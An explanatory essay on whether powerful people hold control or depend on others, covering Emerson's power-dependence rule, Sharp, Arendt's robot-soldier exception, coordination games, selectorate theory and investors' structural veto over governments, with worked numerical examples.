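# Do Powerful People Hold Control, or Does It Rest on Systems They Depend On?

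## What it means to hold power and to depend on others

In the social sciences, power is the capacity to bring about outcomes, including ones that other people resist. Philosophers, sociologists and political scientists have long argued over who has it and how to tell. This is hard partly because almost nobody who looks powerful acts alone. Presidents need soldiers and tax collectors, and business owners need staff, lenders and customers.

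The chief executive of a company can sign a paper to close a factory in a small town, and within a year eight hundred people are looking for work. Yet she could not run the factory herself, because she does not know the machines, and even closing it requires lawyers, managers and the board's approval. Does she control the factory, or do other people, or the market, really determine what she does in her post? The question has become more pressing because some writers expect advanced AI to free people like her from needing anyone, while others expect it to take control from them too.

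A person has control over a system, such as a firm, a state or a market, when a different choice by that person would change what the system does. A chief executive controls a factory's closure, for example, if the factory would have stayed open had she decided otherwise. Dependence is needing something from others that is hard to get elsewhere, and leverage is the influence those others gain from being needed. Discretion is the range of choices a person can make without losing the position that lets them choose. Control and discretion can differ a good deal. For example, a chief executive may be free to choose which of four plants to close but lose her job if she closes none.

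### Four claims in one phrase

People who doubt that a powerful person is in charge tend to say that she only has power because of the system. That statement combines at least four claims that need different evidence.

Powerful people nearly always need others to cooperate, so this need alone does little to show that their control is limited. There is evidence of a limit when an executive's order fails because people do not carry it out, for example when managers delay the paperwork or drivers refuse to move the machines. If many people refuse but the executive finds others to do the work and the order goes through, that is evidence against a limit. Plant closures are harder to judge because closing a plant takes less cooperation than keeping it open. Workers who strike against a closure are withholding labour that the executive no longer wants.

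Another claim is that competition dictates an executive's decision to close a factory, because rivals have moved somewhere cheaper and a firm that keeps its old factory will go bankrupt. If firms that kept such factories did go bankrupt, regardless of who ran them, that supports the claim. But if two firms with the same costs and customers chose differently and both are still trading ten years later, at least one of the executives had a choice. An executive's own testimony is weak evidence, because she would blame the market whether or not she had options.

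Another claim is that an executive can lose her position because the board can dismiss her. One way to test this is to check whether executives who make unwelcome choices lose their posts more often than similar executives who do not. A lack of dismissals is harder to interpret, because boards may be weak or executives may know what their boards won't tolerate and avoid it. A single executive who clearly exceeded those limits and kept the job would be more informative than years without dismissals.

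Last, the phrase can mean that another person in the post would do the same. The best test is a change of leader for reasons unrelated to the firm's performance, such as a sudden death. If the firm then carries on as before, that supports the claim. But boards often pick successors who resemble the previous leader, which would hide the difference a person makes. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that she lacked control, because identical choices suggest constraint only when the people choosing want different things. Suppose any of ten likely candidates would have closed the factory. Perhaps each could have kept it open without losing the job, but all ten preferred the savings.

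In practice, a person can be powerful in one respect and dependent or constrained in another. A monopolist has no rivals but still needs workers. A shopkeeper who owns the shop outright answers to no board but may have no freedom to set prices.

Taken to its limit, the competition claim would mean that nobody has power, not that the market has it instead of the executive. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) argues that calling something an exercise of power assumes that the person could have acted differently, which would be impossible if structure determined everything. Lukes thinks people choose within limits that widen and narrow over time. His example is housing in large cities. A shortage of affordable homes may be the unplanned result of what renters, lenders, developers and planners each do for their own reasons, in which case no one controls it. But if an identifiable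 landlord or politician could make a difference by acting otherwise, that person has power over the outcome, even while doing nothing.

### Having power and using it

A chief executive who has never closed a factory may still be able to close one. Lukes and the political theorist Peter Morriss both think that serious scholars have overlooked this obvious point, and they warn against two mistakes. The "exercise fallacy" is to equate power with visibly getting one's way. In Lukes's view, political scientists made this mistake when they measured power by counting who won recorded decisions. By their method, a union would look weak if it never went on strike because management always settled early. The "vehicle fallacy" is to equate power with the means of exercising it, such as money or weapons. Lukes points out that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq,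 but that this did not give it the power to get what it wanted there.

Power may be greater when nobody sees it being used. When journalists under an authoritarian government censor themselves, the government doesn't have to censor them. Subordinates can also hold this kind of power. A workforce that has never refused an order may have no leverage, or it may have so much that no manager gives an order it would refuse. The record of obedience is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires asking what would happen if a manager gave an order the workers strongly opposed.

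Assessing a person's power also depends on which circumstances are considered. Lukes distinguishes what a person can do only in present circumstances from what the person can do across a range of them. A voter may decide one election because everyone else happens to have split evenly, but have no effect on the next. Likewise, a ruler whose officials all happen to agree with him can get a lot done this year, but that doesn't show how much he could do against their wishes, which is most of what people are arguing about when they call power borrowed.

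Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy, arguing that resources are a fair measure of power if they are compared with what other people have. A million pounds buys far more influence in a poor village than at an auction full of billionaires. This seems right, and it shifts attention from a person's own resources to those of the people they deal with. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, argues that Lukes undermines his original essay's argument by conceding that it dealt only with the exercise of power. Their dispute concerns Lukes's theory of domination, and both accept that having a capacity is different from using it.

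The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued in *Discipline and Punish* that power is "exercised rather than possessed". On this account, a dominant class's advantage is the overall effect of the positions it occupies, not a privilege it owns. The people it dominates help to pass that effect along, as a foreman passes on pressure that he is also under. In a lecture that Hendricks (2014) excerpts in *Michel Foucault*, he added that nobody appropriates power as one appropriates wealth. Foucault (1983), in *The Subject and Power*, held that power "exists only when it is put into action", and only over people who are free to respond in more than one way. He therefore considered a slave in chains to be under physical constraint rather than in a power relation.

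Read literally, this view embraces the exercise fallacy. Some of the disagreement is about words. Lukes reports that Morriss observed that the French *pouvoir* lacks the sense of ability that *puissance* has, and concluded that Foucault had nothing to say about power in that sense. Lukes finds this too dismissive, since Foucault was asking how the powerful get people to comply willingly. Still, the question about the chief executive is hard to answer without treating power as an ability, because threats that no one carries out and strikes that no one calls are a large part of what needs explaining.

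Foucault's emphasis on relations holds up despite the objection, and so does a qualification he made late in life. In an interview that Hendricks also excerpts, Foucault said that wives in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries could deceive their husbands, take money from them or refuse them sex, but that none of this ever reversed the situation. He called such fixed arrangements states of domination. So people can have and use real means of resistance without changing the balance of power.

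### Emerson's rule

The American sociologist Richard Emerson also refused to treat power as a personal attribute, and he came up with something closer to arithmetic. To say that someone "has power" is empty, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued, until one says over whom. He began with dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson then equated the two:

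P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and at the same time B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Emerson defined power as potential, so the rule does not commit the exercise fallacy of equating power with its use. A's power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how available it is elsewhere. Emerson did not say exactly how these two factors combine, so any figures put into the equations, including the ones below, are only illustrations. Researchers have tested the rule itself in the laboratory.

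Suppose only one engineer at the factory understands the furnace controls, and training a replacement would take a year. He owns a house in the town, and no other employer within reach needs furnace engineers. Suppose also that each side's dependence on the other is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three things might happen next.

| Situation | Company's dependence on engineer (his power over it) | Engineer's dependence on company (its power over him) | Advantage | Average dependence |
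|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 8 | Neither | 8 |
| A rival plant opens nearby and wants engineers | 8 | 3 | Engineer, by 5 | 5.5 |
| The company finds a contractor who knows the controls | 2 | 8 | Company, by 6 | 5 |
| The engineer writes a manual, then takes a house loan from the company | 6 | 10 | Company, by 4 | 8 |

When the rival plant opens, the engineer gains leverage even though his skills haven't changed. He can now leave easily, so the threat of dismissal has lost most of its force, and he can ask for more money or turn down weekend shifts. The contractor's arrival has the opposite effect. The furnaces still go cold without someone who understands them, but the plant no longer has to rely on the engineer. Emerson asked whether people value physicists more than plumbers because physics contributes more or because physicists are harder to replace, and he thought scarcity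 was the main reason. If he was right, a worker can be essential to production and still have almost no leverage, so long as others could step in.

The average in the final column is Emerson's measure of how tightly a relationship holds together. It is 8 both at the start and after the manual and the loan, even though the two sides began as equals and the company ends with a clear advantage. People who are evenly matched can still have power over each other. Emerson's example was Leopold and Loeb, two young men who committed a murder together in Chicago in 1924. They were as evenly matched as any pair of casual friends, but each had a hold over the other that casual friends never have. If we know only that two sides depend on each other, we therefore can't tell how strong the hold is or who has the upper hand.

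The rule fits physical force less well. Lukes quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who distinguished holding a man in bonds, which controls only his body, from ruling him through fear or favours, which works only while the fear or hope lasts. Fear and favours fit Emerson's equations easily, since a frightened man wants to be spared and only one person can spare him. A man in a locked cell may want nothing from his jailer, but the ruler who put him there needs the jailer, so the rule still applies to the ruler and the jailer.

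### When dependence limits control

Emerson thought that lopsided relationships tend to shift because the stronger side uses its advantage and the weaker side tries to escape its disadvantage. The weaker side can stop caring about what the other provides, or find it elsewhere. It can also give the stronger side status or other rewards that the stronger side would hate to lose, or join with others who could replace it. If the engineer and the contractor agree to refuse together, the company's dependence on the pair goes back up to 8, but if one backs out, the other is as replaceable as before.

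Most leaders face this last situation on a larger scale. The company depends heavily on its eight hundred workers but hardly at all on any one of them. Emerson's equations apply to actors, and a workforce counts as an actor only if its members can act together. Lukes likewise attributes power to groups only if they have no coordination problem or can overcome it. The workers need joint refusal, meaning that enough of them withdraw cooperation at once to stop an order or remove the person who gave it. Without it, the company can bargain with each worker separately, even though it depends on them as a group.

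Depending on others limits a leader only if those people are also willing to withdraw their support. Emerson imagined a university dean who makes a professor hand in grades on time. The dean succeeds because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean used the same sanctions to make the professor polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. The dean needs the faculty just as much in both cases, but only the second order would make them withdraw their support. A leader can thus depend on people completely and still have wide discretion over whatever they approve of, fail to notice, or do not mind enough to oppose.

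Dependence limits a leader's control only if the people the leader depends on are able and willing to withdraw. A large group isn't necessarily more able to do so than a small one. Eight hundred workers whom a company can replace one at a time may restrain its chief executive less than one engineer who has another job offer.

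## The argument that rulers depend on those who obey them

Rulers need soldiers, tax collectors and jailers, so a long line of writers has concluded that the people who obey a ruler supply the ruler's power and can take it back. The writers disagree about whose obedience matters and how hard it would be to withdraw.

Étienne de La Boétie, later a judge in Bordeaux, made this argument bluntly as a young man around 1550. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which Harry Kurz translated in 1942, he asked how a million people come to serve one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He wrote that the tyrant spies on his subjects with their own eyes and tramples their cities with their own feet, so nobody needs to attack him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he told them, and the tyrant will topple like a huge statue that has lost its pedestal. La Boétie thought this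 would require no sacrifice, and added that he would not urge the people to recover their freedom if it did.

La Boétie thought people obey partly out of habit. The first generation submits to force, and its children grow up thinking that submission is natural. He considered guards mostly for show, since the archers at the palace gate turn away the badly dressed but can't stop well-armed men, and more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. He argued that a tyrant is kept in place by a chain of people who profit from his rule, and he called this the "secret of domination". Five or six confidants share the tyrant's plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and another six thousand, who run the provinces and the finances, owe their posts to the six hundred. Below them are a hundred thousand more, perhaps millions, so that almost as many people gain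 from the tyranny as would gain from liberty.

This is hard to reconcile with the first half of the essay. People who profit from a tyranny have no reason to resolve to serve no more, and everyone else has to contend with them.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume started from a similar premise two centuries later. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed because there are so many of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant the beliefs that the government is useful, that these rulers have a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He thought this held even for military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who made up his army, "like men, by their opinion". The sultan in this example depends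 most on the people with weapons, a much smaller group than La Boétie's million.

Hume treated fear as secondary. A tyrant's physical strength does not reach very far, so anyone who fears him from across the city must be thinking about what other people would do for him. Beyond his own reach, Hume wrote, a tyrant's power rests on our own opinion or "on the presumed opinion of others". Hume made the remark in passing, but the main objection to the argument is based on it.

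### Sharp's sources of power

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent protest, turned the argument into a practical theory that activists in many countries have used. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, listed six things that a ruler needs:

- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
- enough people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
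- habits and beliefs that favour obedience
- material resources such as money, property and transport
- sanctions, meaning the ability to punish

Other people supply every source of a ruler's power, including the ability to punish. A ruler who loses authority can fall back on punishment, but that takes police and soldiers, whose loyalty has to rest on something other than punishment. Punishment also works only if its targets fear it enough to start cooperating again. Sharp concluded that rulers fail to get their way in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse to cooperate and how much the rulers need them.

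Sharp was more cautious than La Boétie about how easily this happens. Refusal has to be widespread and continue despite punishment. He conceded that when a unified minority rules a majority that has no organisations of its own, the subjects are usually incapable of joint opposition and "can be dealt with one by one". He therefore emphasised churches, unions, villages, professions and other bodies that can act without the state's permission. A ruler who has broken or absorbed these bodies still needs his subjects as much as before, but has much less to fear from them.

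In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, the social scientist Brian Martin (1989) objected that Sharp still treated consent too much as a matter of individual will. Workers can in principle bring down an oppressive ruler by walking off the job, but differences of pay, status, sex and ethnicity divide them, and the regime may have won some of them over with favours or implicated them in its crimes. Sharp's distinction between rulers and subjects also blurs inside a bureaucracy, where nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Martin nonetheless thought the theory far more useful to activists than its academic rivals. His criticism seems fair, but it concerns how easily people can withdraw their consent and doesn't refute Sharp's claim that rulers need it.

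### Arendt's exception for robot soldiers

The political theorist Hannah Arendt went further than Sharp, partly by giving familiar words narrower meanings. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) reserved "power" for the human ability "to act in concert", which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. A gunman therefore does not have power over his victim in her sense, though he does in ordinary usage. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, does not need many people. She argued that violence depends on power, by which she meant something close to collective support.

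Her main evidence was revolution. Governments have always had such an advantage in weapons, she argued, that further improvements make hardly any difference. They win any violent contest as long as their soldiers are willing to fire. When soldiers no longer are, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. She read the French crisis of May 1968 the same way. President de Gaulle could not rely on commands alone, so he travelled to Germany to see his generals and won their support with concessions. Slave owners were outnumbered by their slaves and relied on the organised solidarity of other owners. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers.

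Arendt thought violence could defeat collective support. She thought Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin or Hitler. In her view, a gun produces instant and perfect obedience, and violence can destroy a people's ability to act together, but it cannot create support for the person who uses it. She also noticed that regimes with no real support can last for years because nobody challenges them. Survival is therefore weak evidence of support. This is a problem for her theory as well as for its critics, because one can always claim that a hated government would have fallen if someone had challenged it.

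Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could overturn the dependence of violence on collective support. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay version of the same argument, quotes a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The date was wrong, but the exception follows from her premises. Her argument relies on somebody having to be willing to fire, and a machine that fires on command removes the person who might refuse.

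In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz pointed out that drones can't make a tyrant fully self-sufficient, because people still have to build, program and maintain them. But he thought that programmers and electricians would find it far easier than soldiers and secret agents to justify their work to themselves. If he is right, a ruler who relied on drones would still have helpers who could stop him, but he would have less reason to expect them to.

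Arendt's exception is also only about destroying people, and ruling them takes more than that. A ruler with robot soldiers who wants taxes, harvests and working power stations still needs people to provide them. Sharp argued that rulers need more from their subjects than "grudging, outward forms of compliance". That is probably true of engineers and less true of field hands, whom armed overseers have forced to work for centuries. So robot soldiers would end refusal by soldiers, which Arendt thought decided revolutions. Farmers and technicians could still refuse to work, but the guards would never join them.

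### Obeying because everyone else does

La Boétie's subjects could free themselves without being punished only if they all stopped obeying at once. Someone who stops alone goes to prison, and other subjects take him there. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), in *Rule by Fear*, used this to explain how a tyrant could rule people who all hate him. A clerk obeys because he fears the policeman. The policeman would gladly let him go but fears his sergeant, and the sergeant fears officers who are just as afraid of one another. Each of them obeys because he expects the others to keep obeying, even if nobody likes the tyrant or fears him personally. The tyrant's rule therefore depends almost entirely on Hume's "presumed opinion of others".

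Like the company with its eight hundred workers, such a ruler depends on the whole group but not on any particular member. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the restraint of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, by the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (2012), describes a small game they built from his model. A leader can confiscate wealth from two subjects, A and B. Confiscation costs a subject 6 units, and it fails only if both subjects challenge it. Suppose that each subject starts with 8 units and that challenging costs each challenger 1.

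| | B obeys | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | A keeps 2, B keeps 2 | A keeps 2, B keeps 1 |
| **A refuses** | A keeps 1, B keeps 2 | A keeps 7, B keeps 7 |

If both subjects refuse, each ends up with 7 instead of 2. But if A refuses alone, the leader still takes the 6 and A loses another 1 by refusing. Both "everyone obeys" and "everyone refuses" are equilibria, meaning that neither subject would gain by switching alone. Which one they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

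If p is the probability that B refuses, refusing gives A an average of 7p + 1(1 − p). This is more than the 2 A gets from obeying whenever p is above one in six. The ruler can raise that threshold by punishing people who refuse alone. If a lone refuser gets −10 instead of 1, A needs to be about 71% sure that B will refuse.

Refusing together is even harder when more people are needed. Suppose a refusal works only if all ten subjects join, and each subject thinks about the other nine, who are each 90% likely to join, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine join is only 39%. For that chance to reach 71%, each would have to be about 96% likely to join. A ruler can therefore be fairly safe even when almost all his subjects want him gone and would be brave enough to act.

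The same reasoning explains why such regimes can collapse suddenly. If everyone comes to believe that the others are about to refuse, refusing becomes the sensible choice for each of them, even if their opinion of the ruler has not changed. This fits Arendt's observation that obedience can break down overnight. Because the model is compatible with both decades of quiet and an imminent revolution, it explains why people obey better than it predicts when they will stop.

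A ruler can do better than wait for his subjects to mistrust each other. He can take from one subject and give part of the proceeds to another, which is a simple version of La Boétie's chain of profiteers. In Cason and Mui's game, a leader who confiscates 6 units from A alone gains 3, because half of what A loses is destroyed. If he gives 1 of those 3 to B, B has 9 units, whereas helping A defeat the confiscation would leave B with 7. A self-interested B therefore obeys whatever A does, and A, who can see this, obeys too.

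B might help anyway, expecting A to return the favour, and Weingast thought that repeated dealings could sustain such cooperation. Cason and Mui reply that the leader can also take advantage of repeated dealings, by making B the next victim as a punishment for helping A. Some people will still help because they are indignant at the leader, and in the laboratory, joint resistance became more common when participants could signal their intentions to each other.

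Weingast concluded that limits on a government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. A constitution can help create that interest by settling in advance which acts should prompt citizens to resist together. Without that agreement, one citizen may resist when the government closes a newspaper, while another waits until it cancels an election.

### Selectorate theory

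Most rulers don't need the support of a majority. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists asked how many supporters a leader has to keep and how easily he could replace them. Their selectorate theory uses the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and could therefore become one of his essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters he must keep to stay in office. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is often about half of it. In a one-party state with sham elections, S may be millions of people and W a few hundred officers and officials.

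Suppose a challenger asks a member of the coalition to change sides. The challenger can promise a generous share of the spoils, but once in office he can choose his coalition from the whole selectorate and may not need the defector any more. If he chooses more or less at random, the defector's chance of a place is W/S. When that fraction is low, a member who helps to overthrow the leader would probably end up with nothing, so members stay loyal for a modest reward.

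In a simplified case, a government has annual revenue R of $1 billion and a selectorate S of 100,000. A challenger who spends everything on a coalition of W members can promise each one R/W, but a current supporter of the leader has only a W/S chance of collecting it. The promise is worth R/W × W/S = R/S, or $10,000. The leader must match that for each of his W supporters and keeps the rest.

| | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 50,000 |
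|---|---|---|
| Challenger's promise to each supporter | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of collecting it | 1% | 50% |
| What the promise is worth | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Leader's total payments | $10 million | $500 million |
| What the leader keeps | $990 million | $500 million |

With the small coalition, the leader can keep his supporters by paying them a hundredth of what his rival promises, but with the large one he has to pay half. A leader can also gain by enlarging the selectorate. If S rises to one million while W stays at 1,000, the additional people get only a nominal say, but they make each of the thousand supporters easier to replace. The price of a supporter then drops to $1,000, and the leader keeps $999 million. This applies Emerson's point about replaceable people to a whole government.

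The calculation leaves out a good deal. In the full theory, the people who put a challenger in office collect his promise for certain in the first year and face the lottery only afterwards. Suppose that supporters value each year's money at nine-tenths of the previous year's. The yearly payment x that keeps one of them loyal must then satisfy

x / 0.1 = R/W + 0.9 × (W/S) × x / 0.1

The left side is the value of staying with the leader indefinitely. The right side is one guaranteed payment from the challenger plus the chance of a permanent place in his coalition. When W is 1,000, x is about $101,000 and the leader keeps about $899 million. When W is 50,000, x is about $3,600 and the leader keeps about $818 million. The leader still does better with the small coalition, but by about $81 million instead of $490 million. Members of the small coalition get nearly 28 times as much as members of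 the large one, whereas both got the same amount in the simpler version.

The worked case also omits public goods, such as roads, courts and clean water, which benefit people whether or not they belong to the coalition. A leader can keep a thousand people happy with cash, but with fifty thousand, each person's share is smaller and public goods become the cheaper way to please them. This leads to the theory's best-known prediction, that leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods. The worked case also holds revenue fixed, though people may produce less under a ruler who takes everything, and it treats supporters as interchangeable, though a general with a tank division outside the capital can probably demand more than $10,000.

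The argument also assumes that the leader gives supporters the rewards he promised. The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argued that a ruler whom nobody can punish will be tempted to cheat past supporters, so sensible people will hesitate to support him. The ruler can recruit more supporters by gathering his followers into a court, where they would find out if he cheated any one of them and could bring him down together. On this view, some rulers have good reason to solve their supporters' coordination problem. However, the court protects only its own members.

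### Disputes over the evidence

Testing the theory across countries requires measuring W, but no government publishes a list of its essential supporters. The researchers who proposed it built an index from whether the regime was military, how open and competitive the selection of leaders was, and how competitive political participation was. The index has only five possible values and overlaps heavily with standard measures of democracy. If countries with high scores have better schools, the cause could be their leaders' need for large coalitions or something else about democracy.

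To separate the effect of W from that of democracy, the original analysis controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not account for. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), by Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, showed that this is in effect the same as leaving democracy out, because it attributes to W everything that the two measures share. When Clarke and Stone included democracy, many of the original results did not hold up.

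*Retesting Selectorate Theory*, the theorists' reply the same year, accepted the criticism of their method and reported new tests that controlled for aspects of democracy outside their coalition index. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 measures of public goods and private benefits. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson argued in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) that it is often unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition in an autocracy, and they doubted that the theory explains much about how autocracies differ from one another. Two of the theorists have since published a finer measure of coalition size.

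The retests are decent evidence that governments which answer to more people provide more public goods. They are much weaker evidence for the dollar figures above, because a five-step index is too coarse to distinguish a coalition of 1,000 from one of 5,000, and dictators try to hide how much they keep for themselves.

### What dependence on supporters restrains

Hume observed in *Of the Origin of Government* that the sultan is master of any individual's life and fortune but cannot impose new taxes, while a French king can tax as he likes but would find it dangerous to attack individuals' lives and fortunes. The sultan's case fits the coordination model, because a new tax angers everybody at once and each person knows that the others are angry, whereas an execution angers one family and gives the neighbours reason to keep quiet. The French case shows that custom matters as well as the number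 of people harmed. A ruler cannot safely attack one man's property where others have learned to see this as a threat to their own.

The restraint also protects some people much more than others. The economists Desierto and Koyama, in *The political power of civil society*, distinguish political insiders, who can weaken a ruler directly by defecting, from ordinary citizens, who can do so only by making the country so hard to govern that insiders defect. They find that the most effective groups include both. Where citizens lack ties to insiders, a ruler with a coalition of 1,000 has to keep its members content but can treat everyone else much as he pleases, as long as they keep working and don't frighten the coalition.

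Even the supporters a ruler depends on are safer as a group than as individuals. La Boétie pointed out that tyrants regularly ruin their own favourites, as Nero did with Seneca, his former tutor. He also noted that favourites killed most past tyrants because they foresaw their own ruin. A ruler can usually destroy one supporter if the others believe they won't be next.

Like Emerson's dean, a ruler can do whatever his supporters don't mind. If they are content with their payments, he can start a war, build a new capital or persecute a minority, and he risks his position only if the consequences affect them. In the worked example, the leader owes his office entirely to a thousand people, and any few hundred of them could perhaps remove him. Yet he alone decides how to spend about $900 million of every billion, even by the less generous calculation.

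## The argument that markets and institutions direct the people at the top

Some writers conclude that people at the top have little freedom even when nobody around them objects, because competition determines what they must do to stay there. A ruler with contented supporters still has to raise money, and a chief executive with a friendly board still has to sell things.

Karl Marx gave the classic version of this argument in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He treated individual capitalists as "personifications of economic categories" and did not hold them responsible for the system that had formed them. A manufacturer who pays more or invests less than his rivals will have higher costs, lose customers and eventually go out of business. He has to keep expanding his capital just to preserve it, however kind he is. Marx cited twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, among them Josiah Wedgwood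 & Sons, that asked in 1863 for a law limiting children's working hours. The owners wrote that they deplored the long hours but could not end them by any agreement among themselves.

These owners asked for a law that would bind them too, which makes their testimony stronger than the usual complaint about the market. However, the big firms may also have hoped the law would hurt smaller ones.

Competition may constrain officials in the same way. Colin Barker argues that rivalry with the rest of the capitalist world forced the Soviet Union's rulers to pursue accumulation from the first Five-Year Plan onwards, even though the state owned the factories. Because the argument does not depend on who fills a post, some writers extend it to institutions staffed by AI.

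The Danish philosopher Søren Mau developed Marx's idea in *Mute Compulsion* (2023), a study of impersonal domination, meaning subjection to pressure that no particular person exerts. The title is Marx's phrase for what keeps workers at work without violence or persuasion. Mau argues that economic power works through people's surroundings. Someone without land or tools has to sell his labour to eat, even if nobody orders him to. Mau distinguishes this dependence of one class on another from competition within each class, among firms and among workers.

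Capitalists are therefore subject to the market too, but Mau does not conclude that they are in the same position as their workers. Competition pushes employers to speed up work and hold down wages, so the pressure on them increases their control over the people they employ. An owner who dislikes what competition requires can also usually sell the firm and live on the proceeds, while a worker who quits has to find another employer.

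### The Miliband–Poulantzas debate

Competition may explain what owners do, but it is less obvious why governments should serve owners' interests, since most voters own no capital. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the British political scientist Ralph Miliband tried to explain this by looking at who runs the state. He gathered evidence that ministers, senior civil servants, judges and generals in rich countries came largely from the same backgrounds as the owners and managers of big companies, and shared their outlook.

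Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, replied in *New Left Review* that Miliband had mistaken an effect for a cause. He argued that the state serves capital because of its position in a capitalist society, and would do so whoever its officials were. Miliband answered that this "structural super-determinism" reduced officials to functionaries of the system. He added that it was hard to explain on this view why fascist and democratic governments differ so much, since both have presided over capitalist economies.

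If Miliband was right about the importance of background, policy should change a good deal when the children of miners and teachers take over the ministries, whereas if Poulantzas was right it should change little. Both men's positions were less pure than this, and Miliband also wrote about the pressure that business can put on any government. But Poulantzas left it unclear what would stop the new ministers from doing as they liked. Crouch, in *State, Capital and Liberal Democracy*, complained that the Marxist literature still had no acceptable explanation of why the state in a capitalist society must serve capitalism.

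### How investors can veto a policy without meaning to

In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 1977 essay that Jacobin reprinted in 2020, the American sociologist Fred Block argued that most capitalists think about their own profits rather than working out what their system needs and steering the state accordingly. The people who manage the state, whatever their politics, need a reasonable level of economic activity, because a slump reduces tax revenue and turns the public against them. In a capitalist economy that level depends largely on private investment, so investors have a veto over policy even if they never use it deliberately.

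Block described what tends to happen when an elected left-wing government tries to carry out major reforms, drawing on cases including Salvador Allende's Chile. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can reassure them by dropping its plans. If it presses on, prices rise, money leaves the country and foreign lenders hold back. The government then has to give in or impose controls on prices, imports and the movement of money. Those controls threaten individual firms, which stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses an election or falls to a coup. Block thought that conspiracies against such governments were "basically superfluous", because ordinary business decisions were enough to bring the governments down.

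Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who was not a Marxist, reached much the same conclusion in *The Market as Prison* (1982). He argued that the market automatically punishes reform with unemployment and slow growth, even if nobody intends it. *Class, Power and the Structural Dependence Thesis* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, 2020) quotes his claim that economies suffer "simply because we begin to debate or undertake reform".

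This kind of influence is structural power, which comes from other people's need for one's investment, work or services and requires no orders or lobbying. Unlike the joint refusal that Sharp and Kavka discussed, it does not depend on knowing that others will join in. An investor who fears a new tax can protect herself by moving her money whether or not others do the same, and if they do, she benefits from having moved first. Thousands of investors can therefore withdraw at the same time without any organisation, while thousands of workers need a union and a strike fund.

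Block accepted that the veto sometimes fails. In a major war, governments control the movement of money, and military orders keep factories busy. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat to withdraw it is much less effective. He thought this helped to explain how Franklin Roosevelt could appoint a friend and neighbour from outside finance to run the Treasury and take the United States off the gold standard. Investors might normally have moved their capital abroad, but in 1933 they saw few safer places to put it. Once reforms revive the economy, investors can again threaten to withhold investment.

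The evidence for the full chain is mixed. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) studied sixteen rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate tax burdens, especially during economic crises. This fits the argument, although governments may also cut taxes in a slump because they think it will help, not because they feel forced to.

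In France, a harder case, the left won power in 1981 with an ambitious pro-labour programme. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2025) report in *Class struggle and distribution in the United States* that the economist Daniele Girardi found no negative effect on business investment, which kept pace with investment in other industrial countries until 1983. The government turned to austerity that year anyway, after repeated runs on the franc. So currency and bond markets may restrain governments more quickly than factory owners do, as they did after the British budget of September 2022. Chile is less informative than either side has sometimes assumed, because Cold War hostility to Allende makes it hard to tell what investors alone would have done to his government.

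### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein asked whether the veto follows from the logic of capitalism or only from badly chosen policies. In an earlier model of theirs, a single union sets labour's share of income and firms then decide how much to invest. Workers spend everything they earn, so all investment comes out of profits. A union that looks ahead demands less than it could get, because higher wages now would mean less investment and lower wages later.

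Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, then considered a government that can choose its taxes. They concluded that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment, so long as the government taxes the profits that owners take out for themselves and exempts the profits they reinvest.

In a simplified version, owners hold $1,000 billion of capital and earn 10% on it, or $100 billion a year. Each year they withdraw about 3.6% of their combined capital and after-tax profits. This is the best plan for owners who have a certain degree of patience and value each percentage increase in their spending equally. The government wants $25 billion for wage earners and can raise it in two ways.

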